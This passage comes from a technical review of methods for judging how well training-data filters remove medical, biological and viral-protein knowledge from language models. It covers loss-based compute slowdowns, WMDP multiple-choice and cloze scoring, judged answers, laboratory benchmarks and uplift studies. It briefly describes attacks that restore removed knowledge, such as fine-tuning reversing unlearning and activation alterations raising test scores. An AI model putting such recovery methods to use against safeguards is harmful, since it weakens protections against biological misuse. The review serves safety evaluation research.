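*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss also fails to measure which token is most probable. Suppose a model always writes its most probable token and gives the correct one a probability of 30 percent. It will write the correct token if every other token has a lower probability, but not if another has 40 percent. The loss is the same in both cases, so two models with equal loss on hazardous text can write different things about the hazard.

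### Medicine as a stand-in for a hazard

Rathi and Radford trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for larger models. At each size they compared a baseline with three filtered models. One was trained on document-filtered data, one with medical tokens hidden (removal), and one with those tokens visible but not used as prediction targets (loss masking). The forget domain covered diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics.

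They measured loss on three sets of text: PubMed articles for medicine, bioRxiv papers for biology, and papers from arXiv and PhilPapers for everything else. They used a language model to remove medical documents from the non-medical sets and non-medical documents from the medical set. They then dropped tokens that did not belong to each set's domain, using the same sparse-autoencoder method that had labelled the training examples for their token classifier. The medical loss is therefore an average over medical language and excludes common words such as "the" and "of".

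This sharpens the measurement, but it also makes the test depend on the filter's labelling method. If that method overlooks some kind of medical language, the language tends to stay in the training data and be left out of the test, so the test can't reveal the omission. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge a similar overlap in their work, where one classifier both filtered the training data and sorted some of the test documents.

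### From loss to compute

A rise in loss is hard to interpret on its own because the same difference can correspond to very different amounts of training. Cutting loss from 3 to 2, for example, takes far more training than cutting it from 10 to 9. Researchers therefore convert a filtered model's loss into the amount of compute the baseline would have needed to reach it.

The conversion works because loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Over a wide range it roughly follows a power law,

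L = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the baseline's results. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, ln L = ln A − α ln C, with a slope of −α. Solving for C gives the compute at which the baseline reaches any chosen loss:

C = (A / L)^(1/α).

With the filtered model's loss in place of L, this is the compute at which the baseline already predicted the text equally well. Dividing it by the compute of the full run gives the compute ratio, and the inverse of the ratio is the compute slowdown. Roland and colleagues define the ratio as

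compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the filtered model) / L⁻¹(loss of the baseline),

where L⁻¹ is the inverted curve. They could have used the baseline's actual compute as the denominator. But if the fitted curve is slightly off, passing both losses through it lets much of the error cancel. An ideal filter would have a ratio of 0 on the forget domain and at least 1 on the retain domain.

Suppose the baseline's curve is L = 3.0 × C^(−0.05), with C as a fraction of its full training compute, so that it finishes with a loss of 3.0. If the filtered model has a loss of 3.2, the baseline reached that loss after (3.0 / 3.2)^20, or about 28 percent, of its training compute. A filtered loss of 3.6 gives (3.0 / 3.6)^20, or about 2.6 percent, which is a slowdown of about 38 times. Tripling the increase in loss from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore makes the slowdown more than ten times as large.

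The power of 20 comes from dividing 1 by the exponent, so a small error in the exponent has a large effect.

| Exponent α | Ratio at a loss of 3.2 | Ratio at a loss of 3.6 | Slowdown at a loss of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 95 times |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.026 | 38 times |
| 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.048 | 21 times |

A small error in the loss likewise causes a much larger error in the estimated compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1 percent error in the filtered model's loss changes the estimate by about 20 percent.

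The estimated slowdown also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. No model can predict real text perfectly, so loss should level off above zero. Roland and colleagues leave out this floor so that they can invert the curve at any loss. In the worked example, a curve with a floor, L = 1.5 + 1.5 × C^(−0.1), has the same end point as the curve without one, and the same slope there. At a loss of 3.6, the curve with a floor gives a slowdown of 29 times instead of 38. At a loss of 4.2, it gives about 360 times instead of about 840.

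Studies also differ in the baseline results they use. Rathi and Radford interpolated between the final losses of baseline models of different sizes. Roland and colleagues fitted a curve to about 100 measurements taken while training models of a single size. A model partway through a long run usually has a higher loss than one of the same size that finished a shorter run, because its learning rate has not yet been lowered. Slowdowns calculated by the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

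### Slowdowns in the medical experiment

Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text for their 1.8-billion-parameter models, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Both figures were lower for smaller models.

Medical language is scattered across many documents, which helps explain the gap. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of the training documents, while the document classifier flagged only 18 percent of them. A document filter at that setting keeps all the medical text in the documents it doesn't flag. It also removes a lot of non-medical text, because only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

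The 7,000-fold slowdown seems to come from extending the line past the smallest baseline, where an error in the slope has the largest effect. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest run used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest. A baseline with a 7,000th of the largest run's compute would have about 22 million parameters, but the smallest model had 61 million. The measured baselines would still support a slowdown of at least 890 times, and the 30-fold slowdown for document filtering falls well within their range.

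The underlying differences in loss are much smaller. With the exponent of 0.05 from the worked example, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 19 percent above the baseline's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 56 percent above it.

Slowdowns are useful for comparing versions of a filter on models that would all score at chance on an exam. In runs with up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford found that loss masking was about ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training. To test a filter that misses half of its target, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text and let the filter treat the rest as harmless. On the domains that the filter should have kept out, which included virology and cybersecurity, the compute ratio was 0.85, meaning the filtered models had learned almost as much as the baseline.

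### Filtering biology out of Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used the same conversion to compare filtering with a method that confines knowledge to one part of a model. They reserved a small share of the model's weights for biology. Training on an article labelled as biology changed only those weights, which the team set to zero once training ended. An unlabelled biology article could change any weight but mostly changed the reserved ones, so the method is more robust to labelling errors than a filter is.

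The models had 254 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. A weak filter removed the articles classified as biology. A strict filter also removed those classified as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. The table gives the compute penalty, which is 1 minus the compute ratio.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
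|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Reserved weights | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The strict filter raised the penalty on biology by one point and the penalty on the neighbouring sciences by 60 points. A developer who measured only biology, the forget domain, would find the two filters nearly identical. The penalties on general knowledge are negative because more general text replaced what the filters removed.

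Percentages also make large differences near the top of the scale look small. Penalties of 95, 96 and 99 percent correspond to slowdowns of 20, 25 and 100 times, and with rounding alone, a 99 percent penalty could mean a slowdown of anywhere from 67 to 200 times. The 99 percent penalty also lies slightly outside the range of the baselines, because the smallest baseline used about 1.8 percent as much compute as the largest.

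Loss can be converted into an amount of hazardous text instead of compute. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They trained ordinary models on all the English and increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the loss on Spanish each time. A model with reserved weights trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens did no better on Spanish than an ordinary model trained on 965,000. For a hazard filter, a figure like this may be easier to interpret than a slowdown, because it is an estimate of how much hazardous text the model has in effect learned from. Calculating it requires several extra training runs and hazardous text to use in them.

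### Style, vocabulary and averages

A model can predict text poorly because the format is unfamiliar or because it lacks the knowledge. Roland and colleagues controlled for format and also looked at which words had the extra loss. In a sentence about how a herpes virus lies dormant, loss increased on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely changed on grammatical words. They chose their example sentences to illustrate the point, but missing knowledge would produce this pattern.

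Results from Glarou and Jaggi suggest that style and vocabulary can greatly affect the loss when nothing controls for them. In their 113-million-parameter models, document filtering was meant to target medicine and spare biology, but it raised the loss on bioRxiv biology abstracts 1.29 times as much as the loss on PubMed. On correct answers to questions, the same filter raised the loss by 1.39 for medicine and only 0.49 for biology. The loss on biology abstracts may have risen more because they are full of technical terms that also appear in medical writing.

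The amount of text needed to undo a filter also suggests that loss depends partly on style. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their filtered model with 1 billion parameters on PubMed, and it matched the baseline's PubMed loss after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel and too little to contain much of medicine. The model probably learned how medical papers are written, and may then have matched the baseline's average loss by predicting the style better and the facts worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, the filtered models had already learned the style from other articles. The weakly filtered model needed about 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, more than half of all the biology in the original training data. The experiments differ in other ways, including model size and how hard the researchers searched for the fastest fine-tuning settings, but those differences alone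 can't easily explain a gap of several hundred times.

An average loss can also hide which knowledge is missing. Suppose a medical test set is half cardiology and half virology, with a baseline loss of 3.0 on each. A filter that leaves cardiology at 3.0 and raises virology to 4.2 gives an average of 3.6. On the curve from the worked example, that average corresponds to a 38-fold slowdown for medicine as a whole, although the model has lost no cardiology. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the most hazardous subfield makes up 2 percent of the test tokens, a filter could miss it entirely and the average would hardly change. Reporting a separate loss for each subfield, with its own baseline curve, would reveal both errors.

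Shilov and colleagues checked for a related distortion, in which a few tokens with extreme losses drive the average. They plotted the loss of every token in their biology test set and found that their method had raised losses moderately across many tokens. A few extreme values therefore don't explain the higher average, but the plot doesn't show whether the model retained some branches of biology better than others.

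### Methods that act directly on the loss

Held-out loss on medical text measures how well a model predicts medical tokens, which is what loss masking stops it from learning to do. Rathi and Radford therefore call the metric "privileged" by loss masking. The model still reads the masked tokens as context for later words, so it may learn something about what they mean while remaining unlikely to produce them.

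Part of any rise in loss may come from this reluctance alone. If "catheter" is never a correct answer in training, the model learns to give the word almost no probability anywhere, so each appearance in the test text adds a very large loss. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this after training by adding one adjustable number per token in the vocabulary. These numbers can make a word more or less likely everywhere, but they don't add knowledge of when to use it. The team fitted them on text from both domains, with 100 times more weight on the retain domain, and then measured the loss. They made the same correction for their filtered models, which keeps the comparison fair. Any rise that remains is better evidence of missing knowledge.

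Ranking methods by loss alone can put unlearning ahead of token removal, even though unlearning is easier to reverse. Rathi and Radford applied an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a trained model's internal activations on text from the domain it is meant to forget. The unlearned model's loss on medical text was three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of the increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model to return to the baseline's loss.

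### Loss and practical ability

A slowdown of 7,000 times means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with roughly 22 million parameters would, not that it is 7,000 times less useful to someone with a medical question. The filtered model is larger and has a far better command of grammar and general knowledge, which help with any text, so to have the same loss it must be worse at the specifically medical part. In that respect, the slowdown may understate what the filter removed. But the filtered model is also much better at following an explanation, so it could make more use of a medical textbook in its prompt.

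How much loss matters in practice also depends on the task. A small increase could mean that the model lacks one essential step of a procedure, or that it guesses slightly worse at thousands of unimportant words. Shilov and colleagues caution that loss may not reflect performance on real tasks or show conclusively that a dangerous capability is gone. Roland and colleagues consider it a strong but incomplete predictor of such performance. Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models medical exams. The document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance on two of them, even though their slowdowns differed by a factor of more than 200.

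## Multiple-choice questions as the outcome measure

Chen et al. and O'Brien et al. both judged their filters mainly by how many WMDP questions the trained models answered correctly. This number is easier to understand than a loss, but it depends on how easily a model can guess the correct answers and how the researchers obtain its responses.

### How experts wrote WMDP

WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop. Academics and technical consultants used threat models, which describe the steps of an attack, to write questions about what an attacker would need to know. For biology, the steps run from choosing an agent to designing, building, testing and releasing it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, but later studies use smaller sets. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are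 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The biology questions cover six topics, including the history of biological weapons, research that makes viruses more transmissible, and viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells). Some questions are close to textbook material, such as one about what the enzyme RNA polymerase does when influenza viruses replicate. Others are about the results of particular experiments.

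The writers left out the most dangerous knowledge because a public list of questions and answers about it would help attackers. Their questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Domain experts flagged questions they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information. Lawyers then checked the benchmark against US export controls. The writers also mostly avoided defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because a model without it would be less useful to legitimate users.

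Li and colleagues tested whether the public questions are a good proxy for the 122 sensitive biology questions they had removed and kept as a private test. Two open models had similar accuracy on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is good evidence for the proxy, but it comes from only two models and from a method that disrupts a model's knowledge of a whole field. A filter might instead remove the many papers behind the public questions but miss a few unusual documents behind the private ones.

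WMDP also needs to be paired with a test of the harmless knowledge a model should retain, but both tests can miss harmless virology. In their main results, O'Brien and colleagues measured harmless biology with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out its virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap with WMDP. If a filter also removed ordinary virology, those biology scores might not change. A similar loss has occurred with unlearning, where Li and colleagues' method preserved college biology but greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology questions.

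### Correcting for chance

A model that knows none of the answers to a four-choice test still gets about 25 percent right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25,

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75.

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) uses this correction, which turns an accuracy of 85.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions into 0.80.

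To measure a filter's effect, Chen and colleagues compare the filtered model's margin above chance with the baseline's. This is the same as dividing one k by the other, because the 0.75 cancels:

chance-corrected score = (filtered − 25) / (baseline − 25) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67.

The filtered model kept 67 percent of the baseline's margin over chance, so Chen and colleagues report a relative reduction of 33 percent. Raw accuracy fell by 2.9 points, or 9 percent. The 9 percent figure understates the effect because guessing alone would produce most of the baseline's 33.7 percent accuracy. But the 33 percent figure doesn't show how few questions the baseline could answer without guessing. By the formula for k, that share was about 12 percent for the baseline and about 8 percent for the filtered model.

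Dividing by a small margin also magnifies errors. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy to within 0.4 points. If the two scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent. This calculation does not test whether the 2.9-point gap exceeds the random variation between training runs.

### Answering without the question

The correction assumes that a model guesses at random on questions it can't answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, much better than random guessing, probably because a correct answer often needs more qualifications than an invented one. This rule requires no knowledge of biology, yet it scores higher than both of the filtered models in their main comparison, which scored 39.9 and 41.2 percent.

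The team then hid the questions from three larger models and showed them only the four options. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7 percent of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. O'Brien and colleagues' baseline scored 52.8 percent when it could see the questions. Llama 3.3 probably had not memorised the questions, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

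All three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8 percent. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 179. The models must therefore have been responding to many of the same cues.

O'Brien and colleagues call these 405 the shortcut questions, but some of the cues are biological knowledge. In the question about RNA polymerase, the three wrong options describe things the enzyme does not do, so a reader who knows virology can pick the true statement without seeing the question. The filtered models' results support this reading. Removing text about biological threats should have had little effect on a model's ability to spot the longest answer, yet on the shortcut questions the baseline scored 73.3 percent and the model trained with the blocklist throughout scored 49.1 percent. After correction for chance, the reduction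 is 50 percent on the shortcut questions and 47 percent on the others, so both groups of questions seem to measure hazardous knowledge.

### The robust subset and cloze scoring

O'Brien and colleagues made two repairs. For the first, they dropped the shortcut questions, which left a robust subset of 868. Cues remain in it, because a question stayed in if even one of the three models got it wrong. The published scores imply that, without seeing the questions, the three models would get between 27 and 34 percent of the robust subset right. That is much closer to chance than before, though 34 percent is also about what the filtered models scored with the questions in view. (The set called "WMDP-Bio-Robust" in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* is a different one, with 811 paraphrased questions.)

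The second repair changes how the model answers. In the usual format, the prompt lists the options with the letters A to D, and the model's answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. With cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The researchers run the model four times, once with each option written out as the answer, and calculate

score = (1/n) × the sum of ln p(token | question, preceding tokens)

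over the n tokens of the option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This is the option on which the model has the lowest loss.

Dividing by the number of tokens, n, keeps the method from favouring short answers. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of one option probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and the four tokens of another 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The log probabilities sum to −3.0 and −3.9, which would favour the short option, but they average −1.5 and −1.0, so the method picks the long one.

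Some questions make no sense without the list of options, such as those that include "all of the above". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and removed them, which left 1,076. Cloze scoring prevents the model from comparing the options with each other, which blocks many of the tricks that help in an exam. But a model that has learned a fact in different wording may give a higher score to a wrong answer in a more familiar style.

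### How the readout changes the verdict

In their main results, O'Brien and colleagues compare two filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist throughout training. The weak filter switches to the two-stage version for the annealing phase. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
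| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| 1,076 questions with cloze scoring | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |

The strong filter does better on the full set and with cloze scoring, while the weak filter does better on the robust subset by 0.8 points, or about seven questions. The strong filter's lead on the full set comes entirely from the shortcut questions.

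The paper's own tables differ from one another by almost as much. The baseline's score on the robust subset appears as 42.97, 43.20 and 43.55 percent in different places, and the strong filter's as 34.68 and 35.37. The strong filter's reported score on the full set is 39.9 percent, but its parts average 39.3. The weak filter leads on the robust subset whichever figures are used, but a developer shouldn't choose between the two filters on this evidence.

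O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with the two other combinations of filters. Of the four filtered models, the one with the lowest score on the robust subset had the highest cloze score. Every filtered model scored well below the baseline on both tests, so the evidence that filtering works is much stronger than the evidence about which filter works best.

The size of the effect also depends on the scoring method. After correction for chance, the strong filter reduced the score by 47 percent on the robust subset. With cloze scoring, the reduction was slightly more than 100 percent because the filtered model scored just below the 25 percent expected by chance. The first result suggests that the model retained about half of the baseline's knowledge, and the second suggests that it retained none. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since the cloze set still includes many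 shortcut questions. At least 671 questions are in both sets, and scoring them both ways would isolate the effect of the scoring method.

The test format also affects how filtering compares with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions but slightly worse with cloze scoring.

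Two other results suggest that multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. In the first, the team attacked the models by altering their internal activity, after tuning the alterations on 32 other questions. The attack raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their cloze scores. The team suspects that it brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, since 32 questions are too few to teach a field. In the second, the team trained filtered models on documents containing deliberately false biology. The models' hazard scores often rose, which the team also attributes to test-taking tricks.

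### Practice with the format

A filter might also lower a score for a reason unrelated to hazardous knowledge. Training data contain exams, and if a biology filter removed some of them, the filtered model would have had less practice with multiple-choice questions than the baseline.

To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the baseline and the model with the weak filter extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set. They first filtered these documents with the blocklist so that the practice wouldn't teach the models anything hazardous. If the filtered model had scored low for lack of practice, it should have gained more than the baseline. On the robust subset, the baseline rose from 43.6 to 45.6 percent and the filtered model from 33.9 to 35.8. Both gained about 2 points, so the gap stayed at nearly 10 points.

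Neither model seems to have needed the practice. Both models' MMLU scores fell by 2 to 3 points, even though the practice questions came from the same source as MMLU. The annealing data already included 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of instructions and exercises with many multiple-choice questions. A team that trains its models only on web pages can't assume the same result and would have to repeat the check.

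### The floor for small models

Chen and colleagues' baseline scored only 8.7 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing, so even a perfect filter could not have lowered the score by much more than that. Some of the 8.7 points may also come from cues in the answer options. With a still weaker baseline, the chance-corrected score becomes almost meaningless. If the baseline scored 27 percent and the filtered model 26, the chance-corrected reduction would be 50 percent, although the scores differ by only one point.

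A good filter can also lower a capable model's score to about chance, where the test can't detect further improvement in the filter. The cloze scores of O'Brien and colleagues' four filtered models range from 24.4 to 26.8 percent, close to chance. One of these models may still have learned much more than another, and held-out loss would show the difference. Cloze scores can also fall below 25 percent. A model without the relevant knowledge still assigns higher probability to some wordings than to others, so it will score below 25 percent if the wrong answers tend to have the more familiar wording.

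### The ceiling for strong models

Many current models score far above the roughly 50 percent that O'Brien and colleagues' baseline scored when they stopped training it. The highest scores in the table come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company published under its later name, SpaceXAI. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat lower scores. The table also includes two open-weight models from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. All scores are percentages.

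| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4 | 76.5 | not given |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3 | 73.3 | not given |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 82 | 71 | not given |

xAI gives human baselines of 61 percent for biology and 43 percent for chemistry, and notes that these probably underestimate experts who know the particular subject of a question well. Chemistry still separates models better than biology does. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, scores on the chemistry questions range from 58.6 to 78.2 percent.

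A filter has plenty of room to lower a baseline score of 90 percent. But a model with that score has already learned nearly everything the test covers, so the score can't measure how much more it knows, including the more dangerous knowledge that the test's writers left out. Grok 4.6 scored 90.0 percent on the biology questions, slightly below the 90.9 percent of its predecessor, Grok 4.5, but it scored 80.7 percent on a set of practical laboratory questions, where Grok 4.5 scored 71.1 percent.

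Redundancy in the training data may add to the problem. If a hundred documents state the same fact, a filter that removes 90 of them may leave a strong model's answer unchanged, so the score would barely fall even though most of the hazardous text was gone. Stronger models are probably also better at guessing. If larger models can get half the questions right from the options alone, a filtered version might score 50 percent with little hazardous knowledge, and a correction that assumes a floor of 25 percent would understate the filter's effect.

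The WMDP questions have been public since March 2024, so newer training data may contain them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such contamination can inflate a model's apparent capability. In a filtering experiment, it could also inflate the filter's apparent effect. Web pages that reproduce the biology questions are full of technical terms about viruses, so a filter would probably remove them. Only the baseline model would then have seen the answers. A filter built from WMDP material, like that of O'Brien and colleagues, may be especially likely to remove such pages.

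Results from Amazon suggest that a high multiple-choice score can leave much of a model's ability unmeasured. Krishna and colleagues tested three of the company's models, which scored between 82 and 84 percent on the WMDP biology questions. Nova 2.0 Lite and the older Nova 1.0 Pro had the same WMDP score, but on a test that requires long written answers about real laboratory protocols, Nova 2.0 Lite solved 24 percent of the tasks and Nova 1.0 Pro solved 11 percent.

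## Open-ended and practical tasks as the outcome measure

Recall questions measure whether a model knows a fact. Someone who uses a model for a real project also needs help carrying out a procedure, working out why it failed and planning what to do next. Tests of these abilities come closer to the harm a hazard filter should prevent, but they cost more to run, and most need a much stronger model.

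### What recall questions miss

O'Brien and colleagues point out that the WMDP biology questions test only factual knowledge. Real assistance with a biological threat might also require a model to interpret images or use software tools.

In cybersecurity, a model can score well on knowledge tests and still fail practical tasks. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored above 85 percent on two tests of security knowledge. Krishna and colleagues then tested it on CyBench, a set of 40 practical challenges in areas such as code-breaking and web security. It improved on an older Amazon model mainly on challenges rated easy or very easy. In one challenge it correctly identified the flaw in a program but never produced a working attack, and in others it succeeded only when the researchers guided it through the steps.

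Long tasks also magnify small weaknesses. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of success = p^n.

If a task has 20 independent steps and all of them must succeed, a model that completes 95 percent of steps finishes the task 36 percent of the time, and one that completes 90 percent finishes it 12 percent of the time. A filter that lowered the per-step success rate from 95 to 90 percent would therefore prevent about two thirds of the model's successes. This calculation overstates the effect for a model that notices its mistakes or looks up what it doesn't know, because such a model can repeat a failed step.

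Some practical tests count completed steps, so a model that doesn't finish the task still gets a useful score. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

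### Judged free answers

Free-answer tests, in which a model answers in its own words and a person or a stronger model grades the answer, work on fairly small models. Rathi and Radford gave this kind of test to their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to hold a conversation, using 460,000 examples, and then asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people often type into search engines.

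Claude Sonnet 4 judged each answer by three yes-or-no criteria:

- Correctness: the answer is factually true, whether or not it addresses the question.
- Relevance: the answer at least attempts to address the question.
- Coherence: the answer reads as fluent English, whether or not it makes sense.

Token filtering made the answers about ten times less likely to be correct and about four times less likely to be relevant or coherent. Document filtering had a milder effect. A figure caption in the paper gives different ratios, up to 20 for correctness and 3 for the other two criteria. Such ratios are unstable when few answers pass. If the judge accepted 60 percent of the baseline's answers, the ratio would be 10 for a filtered model with 6 percent accepted and 20 for one with 3 percent.

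When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model correctly described food contaminated with a toxin-producing bacterium. The document-filtered model connected botulism with food but attributed it to salmonella and fungal toxins. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying and social media, and the one trained with medical tokens hidden described a disorder of cell division. The multiple-choice medical exams did not show these differences, because the filtered models scored near chance on two of them. A free-answer test can still separate such models, because a model can't reach 25 percent by guessing when it has to write the answer itself.

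The correctness criterion is lenient because an answer passes if its statements are true, even if they don't address the question. When asked whether retinal damage from diabetes can be corrected, one filtered model gave general advice on diet and exercise. A stricter test would count only answers that are both correct and relevant.

Rathi and Radford also checked whether the filtered models had become bad at writing in general. They tested the models on 3,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with medical ones removed, and found a very slight decline. The broken English in the medical answers therefore seems to be specific to medicine, although this check used one training run per method.

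### Laboratory tests for capable models

Tests of laboratory skill need stronger models. Krishna and colleagues ran three of them on Amazon's models, alongside WMDP. In ProtocolQA, the model is given a laboratory procedure with one error and must supply the correct fix. BioLP-bench covers 11 real protocols and requires long written answers, which another model grades. Nova 2.0 Lite beat Nova 1.0 Pro on this test. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems from complex virology experiments. Scores are percentages.

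| Test | Questions | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | not given | 15 | 30 | 29 |

Nova 1.0 Pro also scores well below the other two models on ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. ProtocolQA has so few questions that the one-point difference between Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite represents a single question.

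Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. If a commercial model like Nova 1.0 Pro scores 15 percent, the 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues would probably score too low for the test to show any effect of filtering. Specialists have to write the questions for such tests, but the larger expense in evaluating a filter is training one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, at a scale where the unfiltered model does well.

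### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with a model's help than without it, by comparing a group that has the model with a group that doesn't. The company Nemesys Insights ran an exercise for Amazon with nearly 800 participants to find out whether Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nemesys concluded that the model was below Amazon's risk threshold overall, but found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans. In response, Amazon strengthened the model's safety filters and its monitoring.

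The study tested a finished product that refuses some requests and blocks some content, so its result can't be attributed to the training data. To isolate the effect of a hazard filter, researchers would need to give one group the baseline model and another the filtered model, both without other safeguards. Comparing the baseline group with a third group that has no model would show how much uplift the filter could remove.

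Detecting the difference takes many people. If two groups succeed at rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose that 20 percent of people succeed without a model and 30 percent succeed with the baseline model. A study would need about 290 people per group to show that the baseline helps. If the filter halves that benefit, so that 25 percent succeed with the filtered model, a study would need about 1,250 people per group to show that the filter lowers the success rate. These sample sizes give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Grading the quality of each plan, instead of recording success or failure, could reduce these numbers, but a developer still could not repeat such a study for every filter threshold.

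### Three measures of the same protein filters

Practical measures are easier to apply to specialised models, which can be useful even when small. Maiwald and colleagues built their protein models, which read sequences of amino acids, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used the existing ESM-2 design and trained each model on about 315 billion tokens.

The narrowest of their four filters removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans. The second removed proteins from families of viruses that infect any organism with complex cells, such as animals and plants, and the third removed all viral proteins. The widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The team trained the 3-billion-parameter model only on unfiltered data and on data from each of the two widest filters.

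They then compared the filtered and unfiltered models in three ways. The first was loss, which they measured by hiding one amino acid at a time and recording the probability the model gave to the true one.

The second measure was mutation-effect prediction. Laboratories have made thousands of altered proteins and measured how well each one works. To predict the effect of replacing amino acid a with b, the researchers hid that position and calculated

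score = ln p(b) − ln p(a).

A high score means the altered protein is plausible according to the model. The researchers ranked the mutations by score and compared this ranking with the laboratory's, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They averaged the correlations over 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on non-viral proteins.

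The third measure was contact prediction. When a protein chain folds, some amino acids that are far apart along the chain touch. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on 20 non-viral proteins, then tested whether it could identify such contacts in other proteins.

The table shows what happened on viral proteins. The figures for mutations and contacts come from the filter that removed all viral proteins.

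| Parameters | Loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | worse | not significant | no clear fall |
| 35 million | worse | not significant | no clear fall |
| 150 million | worse | not significant | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | worse | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | worse | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A team with only the small models would have concluded from loss that the filter worked, but would have found no significant effect on mutation-effect prediction. The small unfiltered models were poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations, so filtering could lower performance only slightly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the filtered one. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

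The side effects also depended on the measure. The filters barely changed loss on non-viral proteins, but contact prediction on them improved by 0.6 to 0.7 points in the two largest models.

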